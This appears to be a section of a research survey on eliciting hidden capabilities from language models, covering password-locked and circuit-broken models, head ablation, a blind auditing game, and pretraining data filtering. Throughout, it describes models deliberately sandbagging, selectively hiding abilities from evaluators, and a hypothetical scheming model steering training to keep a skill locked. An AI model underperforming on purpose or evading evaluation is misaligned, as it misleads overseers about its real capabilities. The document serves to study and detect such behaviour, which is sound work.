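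Tan and colleagues also stored the computations that the password triggers and inserted them into runs without it. This necessarily restored the full ability of both ordinary and circuit-broken models, because it is mathematically equivalent to putting the password in the prompt. More surprisingly, computations from a wrong password worked just as well. The locks had been trained only on prompts with the right password or none, so the models were never trained to distinguish the right password from similar strings. Greenblatt and colleagues' setup, which includes wrong passwords, is a stricter test.

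### Adding noise and disabling attention heads

Two further methods change the model without teaching it any answers. Noise injection adds random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution to all the weights. The hope is that sandbagging is easier to disrupt than the ability it hides, so a moderate amount of noise will disrupt the sandbagging but not the ability. The evaluator needs some questions with known answers to choose how much noise to add and to check whether the score rises.

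Attention-head ablation is more selective. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, look for heads whose relations to other heads change when a model sandbags. They run the model on the same questions in an honest and a sandbagging condition and record each head's output just before the answer. For every pair of heads i and j they calculate

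S = −½ Σ log(1 − ρ²)

where each ρ is a correlation between the two heads' outputs across questions. With one correlation of 0.9, S is about 0.83, and with one of 0.3 it is about 0.05, so strong relations dominate. They link the top 25% of pairs and use the honest runs to sort the heads into groups that tend to vary together. They then pick the heads that lose the most links within their own group during sandbagging, and set those heads' outputs to zero at the last token of the prompt.

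For a password-locked model, the honest condition would normally require the password. Niyigaba and colleagues avoid needing it by starting the model's reply with a short phrase that commits it to giving the correct answer, a technique called prefilling. This recovers part of the ability without any demonstrations, and that part is enough to identify candidate heads.

They tested these methods on the locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*. "Base" and "instruct" are versions of the model before and after training to follow instructions. Scores are percentages, and those for noise and training are averages of five runs.

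| Method | Password-locked base | Password-locked instruct | Circuit-broken base | Circuit-broken instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise injection | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Head ablation followed by training of the chosen heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |
| Head ablation alone | 57.6 | 51.4 | 61.1 | 36.8 |
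| Prefilling alone | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |

Niyigaba and colleagues emphasise their own trained method (the fourth row), which beat noise and ordinary fine-tuning on three of the four models. The simpler methods deserve at least as much attention. Head ablation alone did better than ordinary fine-tuning on all four models without any demonstrations, although its scores come from a separate comparison in the same paper. Prefilling, which requires no access to the weights, did almost as well on three of them. The more elaborate methods had a clear advantage only on the circuit-broken instruct model. These locks evidently gave little protection against prompting, and Greenblatt and colleagues concede that their own locks are also a poor test of prompting.

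The fine-tuning scores are low partly because the researchers used so little data. All the demonstrations were correct answers to MMLU questions, and the researchers did no anti-refusal training. They used four demonstrations in the experiments on prompted sandbagging described below, and report no different number for the locked models. Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred to unlock MMLU. The table therefore compares the methods for evaluators with almost no data, and doesn't show that head ablation would beat fine-tuning on a full set of demonstrations.

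The paper also doesn't name the benchmark behind these scores, so it is unclear how close the demonstrations were to the test. The fine-tuning was on-task training if the benchmark was MMLU, but mostly cross-task training if it was WMDP. Scores with the password are missing too, so readers can't calculate the recovery fraction. The noise results still look like failures, since guessing would score about 25% on any of the paper's three benchmarks.

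The same researchers' experiments on prompted sandbagging give clearer evidence about transfer. They used 400 held-out MMLU questions for all demonstrations and to tune all settings, then also tested the models on WMDP. The table gives WMDP scores in per cent.

| Model | Default while sandbagging | Noise injection | Adapter fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning | Head ablation alone | Head ablation with training |
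|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.8 | 33.1 | 54.1 | 58.6 | 45.5 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.3 | 49.0 | 48.3 | 54.8 | 61.3 | 63.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 48.8 | 42.4 | 54.1 | 57.3 | – | 57.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.5 | 24.7 | 57.9 | – | – | 62.9 |

Four correct answers to general-knowledge questions could not have taught a model much about biological or chemical weapons, so these gains are almost certainly elicitation. This is encouraging for evaluators without examples from the target domain. However, MMLU contains some biology and computer security, and it shares WMDP's multiple-choice format. The models were also sandbagging because a prompt told them to, so the training may simply have made them less obedient, as it did in the pirate experiments.

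Noise was the least reliable method. It lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score, and the results for Llama-3.3-70B had a standard deviation of 17 points across five runs. Full fine-tuning on four demonstrations was also inconsistent, with a standard deviation of 14.5 points for Qwen3-32B on WMDP. With 16 demonstrations, the standard deviation fell below one point and the average rose to 64.1%, close to the 64.9% from head ablation with training. An evaluator who can collect a few more general questions can therefore get most of the benefit by using ordinary fine-tuning.

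The benefit of head ablation depended on choosing the right heads. When the same number of random heads were ablated in Mistral-24B, it averaged 22.2% on WMDP, slightly below the default. Ablating the chosen heads lowered MMLU scores by at most 1.25 points in any of the four models when they were answering honestly. The size of the gain is less certain. For Mistral-24B, one comparison implies a gain of about 29 points on MMLU, while another, on all 13,228 test questions, shows 12 to 18 points, depending on how the relationship between heads was measured.

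Adding noise and ablating heads can both change the model without correct answers from the target domain. But Niyigaba and colleagues chose the settings using labelled MMLU questions, and an evaluator would need similar questions from another subject where the model sandbags. If the model sandbags only in virology, the evaluator will have no other subject in which to find the affected heads.

### How much easy unlocking proves

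In a post about their paper, Roger and Greenblatt say that the ease of unlocking is a good reason to expect capability elicitation to be relatively easy in current kinds of language model, as long as the good answer is salient to the model. They also see it as evidence that models will mostly be unable to sandbag on tasks where people can check the answers. If a model is trained on enough good demonstrations of the exact task, either it can imitate them or each update can push it towards doing so.

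This argument is much stronger for on-task training than for domain-agnostic elicitation. Without examples from the target domain, success depends on how the training generalises, which a password-locked model cannot influence. Roger and Greenblatt warn that a scheming model (one that deliberately deceives its developers to pursue its own goals) might have some control over this. For example, it could improve in the subjects it is trained on while continuing to fail in the one where it is hiding its ability. They therefore think their transfer results may be too optimistic.

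They propose a tougher test in which an opposing team periodically retrains the model during elicitation. The team may choose how the model behaves outside the training data, as long as the model still performs realistically well on that data. An elicitation method that passed would not depend on lucky generalisation. But training on physics and law could hardly pass this test for virology, because the opposing team could keep virology locked throughout.

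The original paper acknowledges other differences. A password lock can be a simple rule, whereas real sandbagging might depend on context in complex ways. Locked models also practised giving good answers during the locking, so those answers may be easier to elicit than an ability a model has never displayed. Real models may produce fewer good answers by chance, which would leave reinforcement learning with less to reward. Some differences could instead make real models easier to unlock. Roger and Greenblatt note that more capable models generally need fewer examples to learn something new.

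Password-locked models are still useful as controls, because an elicitation method that fails on them is unlikely to be reliable on models that hide abilities in other ways. They don't represent a dishonest developer well, since such a developer could add defences against fine-tuning or interfere with the elicitation itself. They also represent accidental underperformance less well than deliberate sandbagging. A model that fails because nobody has found the right prompt may not have a good answer readily available, so a handful of demonstrations might achieve much less than they did with password-locked models.

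## A blind test on sandbagging models

In most elicitation experiments, the researchers know which model is hiding an ability and what it can really do, but real evaluators know neither. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, which reports a test under these harder conditions. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of similar size tried to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tests.

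### The game and its result

The game used five tests:

- BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of reasoning problems.
- BigCodeBench, which asks for the missing body of a computer program's function.
- GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test.
- Intercode CTF, a set of 78 hacking challenges in which the model runs commands to find a hidden string.
- Tic-tac-toe against a perfect player.

The two sandbagging models were password-locked. A model counted as sandbagging on a test if the password, which only the red team knew, raised its score by at least ten percentage points. The other three models were benign, and the rules required them to score no more than five points below the models they came from on the tests that counted for them.

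In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. In the second, it had 80 more person-hours and could also train the models on up to sixteen solutions written by a stronger model. The team could compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model it knew to be benign, but not with the other four models in the test. To win, it had to assign a probability of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each benign model.

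| Model | Description | Probability of sandbagging, without training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Benign, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagged broadly | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Benign, but sometimes switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on the hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a copy of the small Llama with extra layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

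The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Random guessing would have got two or three right on average. The team's first report named Cedar, a sandbagger, as the only model fit to deploy. Prompting misled the team because some benign models improved as much as the sandbaggers did when given apparently unrelated text.

With training access in the second phase, the team corrected its verdicts on Cedar and Maple but changed its correct verdict on Oak to a wrong one. It had rightly flagged Oak in the first phase, partly because a change of prompt raised Oak's hacking score by eight points. It had been even more suspicious of Oak's reasoning score, though Oak was not sandbagging on reasoning. In the second phase, the team trained Oak on a reasoning answer and on a programming solution, saw no improvement on other tests, and lowered its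 overall probability that Oak was sandbagging to 49%. It had run out of time to make demonstrations for the hacking test. The null result from cross-task training contributed to the wrong verdict, and an evaluator without demonstrations from the target domain would be in the same position.

### Broad and selective sandbagging

The researchers picked one question that Claude Opus 4 could solve and the model usually could not, then trained the model on Claude Opus 4's solution for up to 64 passes. They saved the model at several points and kept the version that scored best on the test the question came from. For cross-task training, they ran that same version on the other tests.

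For each test on which Cedar or Oak did better with the password, the table shows the results of using one demonstration from that test. "Original" is Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model the red team modified to make Cedar and Oak.

| Model and test | Default | With password | Original | After one demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, reasoning | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Cedar, programming | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
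| Cedar, hacking | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Cedar, science | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 0.59 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Oak, hacking | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Cedar also responded to demonstrations from other tests. Training it on one science answer raised its hacking score by 17 points, to about 0.48, which gives a recovery fraction of R = 0.17 / (0.58 − 0.31), or about 0.63. The science answer contained no hacking, so it is very unlikely to have taught Cedar how to hack. The same answer also raised Cedar's tic-tac-toe score by 41 points, to 100%. Demonstrations from every test except tic-tac-toe transferred strongly to the others.

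Oak showed almost no transfer. After the game, the researchers trained it on one reasoning answer, which raised its reasoning score by seven points but didn't raise its hacking score. Oak had scored eight points below the original model on reasoning with or without the password, so this shortfall was probably a side effect of the red team's training. The demonstration therefore recovered most of this apparently unintended loss but none of the hacking ability that the red team had deliberately suppressed.

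Taylor and Bloom conclude in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper* that training a model on a task where it was sandbagging often stopped it from sandbagging elsewhere, but training it on a task where it was already trying generally did not. They call this disappointing, because demonstrations will be hard to get for many of the tasks that matter most. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that training transferred well even between subjects with separate passwords, but their models, like Cedar, were underperforming in every subject the demonstrations came from.

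The evidence for this distinction is still thin. It comes from one broad and one selective sandbagger, both made from the same original model. Oak and Cedar also differ in more than how broadly they sandbag. Oak usually failed the hacking challenges by writing its commands in the wrong format, which a science answer cannot correct.

A single demonstration from the right test may not always be enough either. Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned other password-locked models on a few multiple-choice answers and recovered much less. The demonstrations in the auditing game were worked solutions, which contain far more information than the letter of a multiple-choice answer. The researchers in that game also adjusted the learning rate for each model by hand, so that the model mastered the training question about halfway through training.

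### Why the password score is not a ceiling

Oak's result on the hacking challenges looks impossible at first. One demonstration raised its score from 0.28 to 0.64, while the password raised it only to 0.41. Using the password score as the ceiling gives

R = (0.64 − 0.28) / (0.41 − 0.28) ≈ 2.8

A method cannot recover 280% of a hidden ability, so 0.41 was not the most Oak could do.

Besides locking Oak, the red team's training probably damaged its ability to use tools. The original model scored 0.56 on the hacking challenges, 15 points more than Oak scored with its password. Baobab and Maple, which had no lock, also lost 11 points each on this test when the red team trained odd habits into them, so the test did not count for either model in the game. On tic-tac-toe, which also requires tools, Oak scored 0.37 without the password and 0.39 with it, while the original scored 1.00. Many of Oak's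 games ran out of time, so its scores are unreliable, but they suggest a large loss that the password did not reverse.

The demonstration also helped in ways unrelated to the lock, since the same kind of training raised the original model from 0.57 to 0.63. If 0.63 is the ceiling, Oak's recovery fraction is 0.36 / 0.35, or about 1.03, which is much more believable. Cedar's cross-task recovery fraction falls from 0.63 to 0.17 / 0.32, or about 0.53.

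Part of the gain may be luck. The researchers chose the best of several saved versions using the same test whose scores they reported, which inflates scores. On 78 challenges, five points is about four challenges. Neither effect could account for a rise of 36 points, which is 28 challenges. The cross-task scores avoid the selection bias because the researchers chose the version by its score on a different test.

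A password score therefore gives a minimum for what a locked model can do. Researchers who treat it as the maximum may conclude too early that an elicitation method has recovered all of the model's capability. A method that brought Oak to 0.41 would have R = 1 with the password score as the ceiling, but only 0.37 if the true ceiling is 0.63. When the original model is available, its score after the same training is a better ceiling, but an outside evaluator will rarely have a version known to be free of sandbagging.

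### Anti-refusal training did not help

The blue team also tried anti-refusal training, using about 4,000 examples adapted from earlier work on circuit breaking. It made one pass over them in batches of four, or about 1,000 updates, at three learning rates. Refusals soon fell to nearly zero, but neither Cedar nor Oak improved on any test, and scores on most tests fell.

The damage was worst on hacking and tic-tac-toe, the two tests that require tools. Evaluators often mix a model's ordinary answers into the training data to protect its other abilities. The blue team tried this, but the benign reference model gained nine points, and the team gave up on the method because it could no longer tell whether such a gain meant that a model had stopped sandbagging. After the game, the researchers tried again with lower learning rates and with answers to ordinary chat messages mixed in, but this made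 no noticeable difference.

These results conflict with two earlier studies, by Benton and colleagues and by Hofstätter and colleagues, in which anti-refusal training recovered ability from password-locked models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* offers an explanation in a footnote. The earlier researchers wanted to remove sandbagging rather than detect it, and often used training data much closer to their tests. Such data is more likely to raise scores in both benign and sandbagging models. If this is right, the earlier successes came partly from training on data near the target domain, so they are weaker evidence that anti-refusal training works without such data. The explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it by repeating its experiment with closer data.

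The failure is also unsurprising because Cedar and Oak mostly gave wrong answers or mishandled their tools instead of refusing. The researchers list anti-refusal training among the ways a developer might cause sandbagging by mistake, because a model penalised only for open refusals could learn to comply and quietly do a bad job. They did not observe this in the game.

Adding noise to the weights, which needs no demonstrations, did little better. The researchers tried it only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging. For each model and test, they divided the best score at any noise level by the average score without noise. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tests where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 where they were not. Because the ratio uses the best score, chance alone will usually push it above 1. Noise had typically doubled the scores of models prompted to sandbag, so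 successes with prompted sandbagging may not carry over to sandbagging that developers train into a model.

### Gains in benign models

Training on a demonstration also improved models that were not sandbagging. Baobab's score on the science test rose from 0.55 to 0.65 after training on one science answer. The small Llama gained ten points on the reasoning test after training on either one reasoning answer or one programming solution. A gain on one task after training on another therefore does not show that a model was sandbagging.

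This makes it very hard to turn elicitation into a detector. Cedar scored eight points higher on the science test with the password than without it, but Baobab gained more than that on the same test from a demonstration. A threshold low enough to catch an eight-point gap would also flag Baobab, and one high enough to avoid flagging Baobab would miss many small cases of sandbagging. Taylor and Bloom acknowledge that the game's design contributed to the problem. A password-locked model does better under some condition that the evaluator hasn't found, and so does a benign model that needs a better prompt.

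The benign gains are useful to someone estimating a capability. If Baobab can score 0.65 after seeing one worked answer, then 0.65 is a better estimate of its ability than 0.55. An attacker who fine-tunes the model would also get this gain. The evaluator only has to avoid underestimating any model's ability, and doesn't need to know whether a low score was deliberate.

Tic-tac-toe is an exception because its score could rise without any improvement in the underlying skill. Baobab went from 0.28 to 0.98 after one demonstration, and Maple from 0.05 to 0.59. The opponent always gave the same replies to the same moves, so a model could win by copying the demonstrated game. An evaluator should check for shortcuts like this before counting a gain as elicitation.

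For these reasons, the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* recommends that developers train models on demonstrations from the test itself before measuring dangerous capabilities, even without proof of sandbagging. It adds that detection still matters because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways. It also acknowledges that outside testers do not always have permission to train the models they test, and that good demonstrations may be impossible to write for open-ended tasks.

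### Why unrelated data undoes unlearning but not selective sandbagging

Oak's resistance is puzzling because, in experiments on unlearning, brief training on general web pages restored nearly all of a model's knowledge of hazardous biology. Unlearning is also selective, so selectivity alone cannot explain the difference. No experiment has compared the two kinds of suppression under the same conditions, so the explanations below are inferences from separate studies, and each leaves something unexplained.

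**The training text may need to activate the suppression.** Training can directly correct a fault only if the fault affects the model's output on the training text. The words that seem to trigger RMU's noise, such as "virulence", also appear in general biology papers and occasionally on ordinary web pages. Oak's lock operates in hacking tasks where the model has tools, and a science answer involves neither hacking nor tools. This would also explain the contrast with Cedar, which was underperforming on the science test when the researchers trained it on a science answer.

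Two of Cedar's results fit this explanation less well. Training Cedar on tic-tac-toe, where it was sandbagging, had no significant effect on other tests, perhaps because it only memorised the winning moves. Anti-refusal training also failed, although Cedar's lock was probably active on many of the 4,000 examples, because the red team had trained it to imitate a weaker model on ordinary chat and educational text. The answers in those examples may not have been good enough to distinguish a strong model from a weak one. Unlearning is also harder to explain this way. RMU explicitly trains a model to process general text as it did before, so training on web pages should have little to correct, yet it worked.

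**Unlearning may be more fragile than Oak's lock.** If unlearning adds only a thin layer of interference, almost any change to the weights might disrupt it. The red team built Oak's lock with tens of thousands of examples of good and bad behaviour on hacking tasks, which may have made it harder to disrupt. If unlearning is fragile, that would explain why training on web pages works on unlearned models even when the pages have little to do with biology, and why developers can make unlearning more resistant by training against later fine-tuning.

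But a single hacking solution opened Oak's lock completely, while about 1,000 anti-refusal updates damaged Cedar's performance without opening its lock. Whether a lock survives therefore depends on what the training contains as well as how much it changes the model. A lock might withstand changes made elsewhere but open under training on the tasks it covers. If so, fragility only partly explains why locks open, and the evaluator still needs text that activates the suppression.

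**Ordinary training may undo unlearning more easily than sandbagging.** RMU's noise makes a model's predictions worse whenever it appears. Ordinary training on text penalises bad predictions, so it should tend to remove the noise. A model that imitates a weaker one still writes fluently, so training on ordinary text may do little to change its behaviour.

The DPO model tested by Łucki and colleagues is evidence against this account, since it had no added noise and still recovered after ten harmless examples. But those examples shared the test's format, so they may have directly corrected its learned preference for refusing. Cedar is a clearer counterexample, because it also imitated a weaker model fluently, and one science answer undid much of the imitation.

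**The experiments may differ too much to compare.** The unlearning studies mostly used multiple-choice tests of knowledge, and their training sets ranged from a few texts to many. The cross-task experiments on Oak used one demonstration at a time, followed by a test that required a series of correctly written commands. A model that knows a lot about hacking can still fail such a test by formatting its commands incorrectly. Cross-task training may therefore have failed on Oak because the demonstrations were too few and too different from the test, and training an unlearned model in a similar way might have failed too.

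Cedar also went from a science answer to the hacking challenges, with the same amount of training, and gained 17 points, so the difference between the tasks cannot be the whole explanation. It may matter more for a model whose main fault is in its commands.

The need to activate the suppression seems the best explanation for the difference between Cedar and Oak, but recovery from general web pages probably also requires the suppression to be somewhat fragile. Two experiments on Oak, whose weights are public, would help separate these possibilities and need fairly little compute. One is to train it on the general web text that restored the unlearned models, in similar amounts. If its hacking score rose, the failure of a single science answer would be weak evidence about selective sandbagging in general. The other is to train it on harmless tasks that use the same tools. If that worked and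 the web text did not, it would suggest that an evaluator needs demonstrations that resemble hacking in form, but not demonstrations of hacking itself.

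## When the capability was never learned

Most experiments so far have used models in which someone had hidden a capability. An evaluator testing a real model cannot assume it has one. If the model never learned the subject, its default score is already its ceiling, so the recovery fraction is 0/0 and the evaluator sees only that the score does not change.

To study this case, researchers need a model that they know never learned the capability. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, say the ideal reference would be a model trained from scratch on text that provably excludes the subject, but they consider this prohibitively expensive. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, came close to this ideal for hazardous biology, using a computing contract worth $476,000.

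### Pretraining without the biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens richer in science and instructions. The models shared the same design and training settings and differed only in which documents a filter had removed.

To build the filter, the researchers had another language model extract 6,178 technical terms from the WMDP-Bio forget set. The strong filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. This also discarded much harmless biology. The weak filter did the same in the first phase, but in the second a small classifier checked the flagged documents and those it classified as harmless were kept, so the weak filter removed only 4.96%.

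For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. In another version, they added latent adversarial training, which trains the model to keep the knowledge suppressed while an adversary disturbs its activations.

The researchers used two stricter versions of the WMDP-Bio test because many questions in the full test are guessable. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. One version kept 868 questions, leaving out those that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. The other, a "cloze" test of 1,076 questions, never presents the options together. The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each answer by itself, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice.

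The download page for EleutherAI's unfiltered model, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, lists the scores before any fine-tuning as percentages. Guessing would give a score of about 25% on all three tests.

| Model | Stricter multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
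| Circuit breaking | 29.5 | 29.1 | 43.6 |
| Circuit breaking with adversarial training | 27.4 | 24.4 | 42.7 |

The strongly filtered model and the last model in the table both scored 24.44% on the cloze test, although the first had never learned most of the material and the second was hiding it. That score alone could not show which model was hiding knowledge.

### What further training did

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The circuit-broken models quickly lost their protection, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The paper plots these results without listing the scores. The WikiText runs lasted thousands of updates, whereas a hundred or so were usually enough to undo unlearning in earlier work, so too little training probably does not explain why the filtered models failed to improve.

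In separate runs, the researchers trained the models on the forget set itself, which includes papers that the WMDP question writers had used. The training made two passes over the set, totaling 10,000 updates and 305 million tokens. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the study, reports that every model improved, but the filtered ones remained noticeably below the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking failed after a small amount of this training. The claim that filtered models "resist" 10,000 updates therefore means that they improved without catching up to the unfiltered model.

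Each of these runs took about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 updates is not very many, since anyone able to run a hundred could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be harder to get.

### Recovery speed as a diagnostic

These results suggest a way to tell suppressed capabilities from absent ones. If a score rises quickly after training on unrelated text, the ability was probably suppressed, because the text could not have taught it. If the score rises slowly, and only after training on text from the target domain, the model is probably learning the ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, draws a similar contrast between safety training, which often covers existing capabilities without removing them, and data filtering, which prevents a model from acquiring them.

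Oak, the selective sandbagger in the auditing game, complicates this, because a single hacking solution restored its hacking score but unrelated demonstrations did not. That leaves three patterns:

| Effect of unrelated text | Effect of a little target-domain text | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Score rises quickly | Not needed | Suppressed |
| No change | Score rises quickly | Selectively suppressed, or the text taught the test's format or style |
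| No change | Score rises slowly or not at all | Never learned, or suppressed in a way that withstands training |

An evaluator without target-domain text can identify only the first pattern, in which unrelated text has an effect. If unrelated text has no effect, the capability may be absent or selectively suppressed, and more unrelated text may not show which.

To indicate a suppressed capability, the rise in score must also be larger than the rise in a model that never learned it. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned an unfiltered and a filtered model on 98,764 multiple-choice questions, after removing any that their list of biology terms flagged. On the stricter multiple-choice test, the unfiltered model gained 2.07 points and the filtered model 1.96. A two-point gain from training on unrelated questions is therefore not evidence of hidden biology knowledge.

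Peleg and colleagues propose a test that needs no training. They give a model questions about a subject, then the same questions with the identifying names removed, and subtract the second set of activations from the first. The differences should point in similar directions if the model knows the subject and scatter if it doesn't. In ten models with 7 to 14 billion weights, the test separated questions about Harry Potter from questions about authors invented for a benchmark. This is an easy contrast, because Harry Potter is world-famous and the invented authors don't exist. The researchers also chose the layer that separated the two best for their main results. The filtered and circuit-broken biology models would be a much harder test, because both kinds of model would be answering the same questions.

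### Cases that blur the distinction

A model may have learned only part of a subject. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model with a much laxer filter, which removed 0.94% of documents in the first phase and 2.02% in the second. This model scored 29.4% on the cloze test, between the scores of the unfiltered and strongly filtered models. None of its knowledge was hidden, so elicitation should add little.

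Partial learning and suppression can also occur together. The researchers applied circuit breaking to the strongly filtered model, which lowered its score on the stricter multiple-choice test from 35.4% to 25.0%. If training on Wikipedia removed only the circuit breaking, the score should rise quickly by about ten points and then level off well below the unfiltered model's 43.0%. A fast rise shows that some capability was suppressed, but the level where the score stops rising is a better guide than the speed to how much the model had learned.

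A filter can also miss relevant text. The list of terms caught about 98% of the hazardous-topic papers in a labelled test set, but facts can appear in passing in documents about something else. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that GPT-2 picked up basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. They compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. With document filtering, their largest model (1.8 billion weights) predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. With token filtering, the fraction was about 1/7,000, so document filtering evidently left a lot of medical content in the training data.

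The problem also affects biology foundation models, which are trained on data such as genetic sequences. Developers remove data on dangerous pathogens before training these models. But Scale, a data company, and several partners report that harmful knowledge may persist in the models' hidden layers and that common techniques can recover it. A developer's statement that it filtered the training data is therefore only modest evidence that a capability is absent.

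Guessing causes a different error, since it can make a model appear to have some knowledge that it lacks. The strongly filtered model scored 39.9% on the full WMDP-Bio test, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. On the cloze test, the same model was at chance.

Better guessing can look like recovered knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite biology papers with false information, expecting that training filtered models on them would suppress biology knowledge further. Instead, the training often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the biology-like text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. The false papers are unlikely to have taught the right answers, so a gain after training on biology-like text may reflect neither recovered nor newly learned knowledge. Evaluators should check any such gain on a cloze or open-ended test.

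### Suppression during pretraining

Filtering removes documents from training but gives the model no signal about how to respond to the subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) use some of the removed documents to provide one. They trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion weights, again with medicine as the stand-in. They first filtered out the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of these, to make the model worse at predicting them.

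To measure resistance, they fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, until it predicted unseen PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many million tokens of text each model needed.

| Method | 113 million weights | 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then RMU unlearning | 0.17 | 0.15 |
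| DETER | 0.39 | 2.09 |

DETER raised the requirement to 20.36 times that of document filtering alone in the largest model and 3.05 times in the smallest. It barely affected the largest model's predictions on general text, but it reduced that model's performance on biology questions somewhat more than document filtering alone did.

The filtered model caught up after only about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, which could hardly have contained all the medicine it had missed. Predicting medical papers probably depends a good deal on vocabulary and style, which a model can learn quickly, and the filter may also have left some medical knowledge in place. By contrast, the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still lagged behind on factual questions after 305 million tokens. The two studies used different models, subjects and measures, so their numbers are not comparable. No fixed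 amount of text separates fast recovery from slow learning, so an evaluator needs a reference model trained and tested in the same way as the model being evaluated.

It is unclear whether a capability suppressed by DETER counts as absent. Gradient ascent might prevent the model from learning medicine, or it might hide whatever the model picks up from the remaining text. It clearly hid knowledge in one variant, where the ordinary and suppressing steps shared the optimiser's running statistics, which help set the size of each update. Medical performance in that variant looked much worse after pretraining, but nearly all of the extra damage disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. In the main version, which kept separate statistics, performance returned gradually, as it would if the model were learning medicine.

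But if the filtered model is the standard for ignorance, ignorance alone cannot explain why a DETER model needs twenty times as much text. Something else must also slow its learning, so slow improvement does not prove that the knowledge was missing. Glarou and Jaggi leave for future work whether their models retain some medical knowledge. Fine-tuning one on unrelated text would be a useful test, because a quick rise in its medical scores would show that it had retained suppressed medical knowledge. Until someone runs this test, it is fairer to describe the knowledge as possibly suppressed than as absent.

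For assessing risk, whether a capability was suppressed or never learned matters less than how hard it is to obtain. The largest DETER model matched the unfiltered one after fine-tuning on 2.09 million tokens, 0.010% of the number used in its pretraining. An attacker with a modest collection of papers could do the same, at least by this measure.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model that never learned something can still use that information when it appears in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set. The filtered and unfiltered models answered the questions twice, first from memory and then with the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered model scored close to chance from memory, but when given the abstract, it did nearly as well as the unfiltered model.

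As with web browsing in the gpt-oss tests, an evaluator should therefore report scores both with and without documents. The score with documents still overstates how well a user would do, because the prompt always contained the right passage, which a real user or search tool would have to find first.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that such a model may add little risk when the information is easy to find, because a person could use the search tool directly. That seems right for a single fact in an abstract. The argument is less convincing if the model can read hundreds of papers and combine them into something the user could not have worked out alone, an ability this test did not measure.

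The test with documents can also help reveal suppression. Circuit-broken models often failed even when the documents contained the answer, because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of hazardous text wherever it appears. If a model can read other difficult passages but fails on this one subject, its ability is probably being suppressed, and an evaluator can check this through a chat window without fine-tuning. Success with the documents is much weaker evidence against suppression, since a sandbagging model might still answer when the documents contain the answer.

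Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model gives some protection against both problems, because the model lacks the knowledge and struggles to use what it reads. But no model withstood fine-tuning on biology papers combined with access to the relevant abstract.

### Missing facts and missing skills

The open-book result also shows that the filtered models could still read a technical passage and answer questions about it, even though they lacked facts about hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge because that knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents. They contrast this with tendencies such as toxicity, which don't depend on precise information. They tested a 1.7-billion-weight model whose developers had filtered out toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly harder to fine-tune to comply with harmful requests than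 an unfiltered model, and it was easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt.

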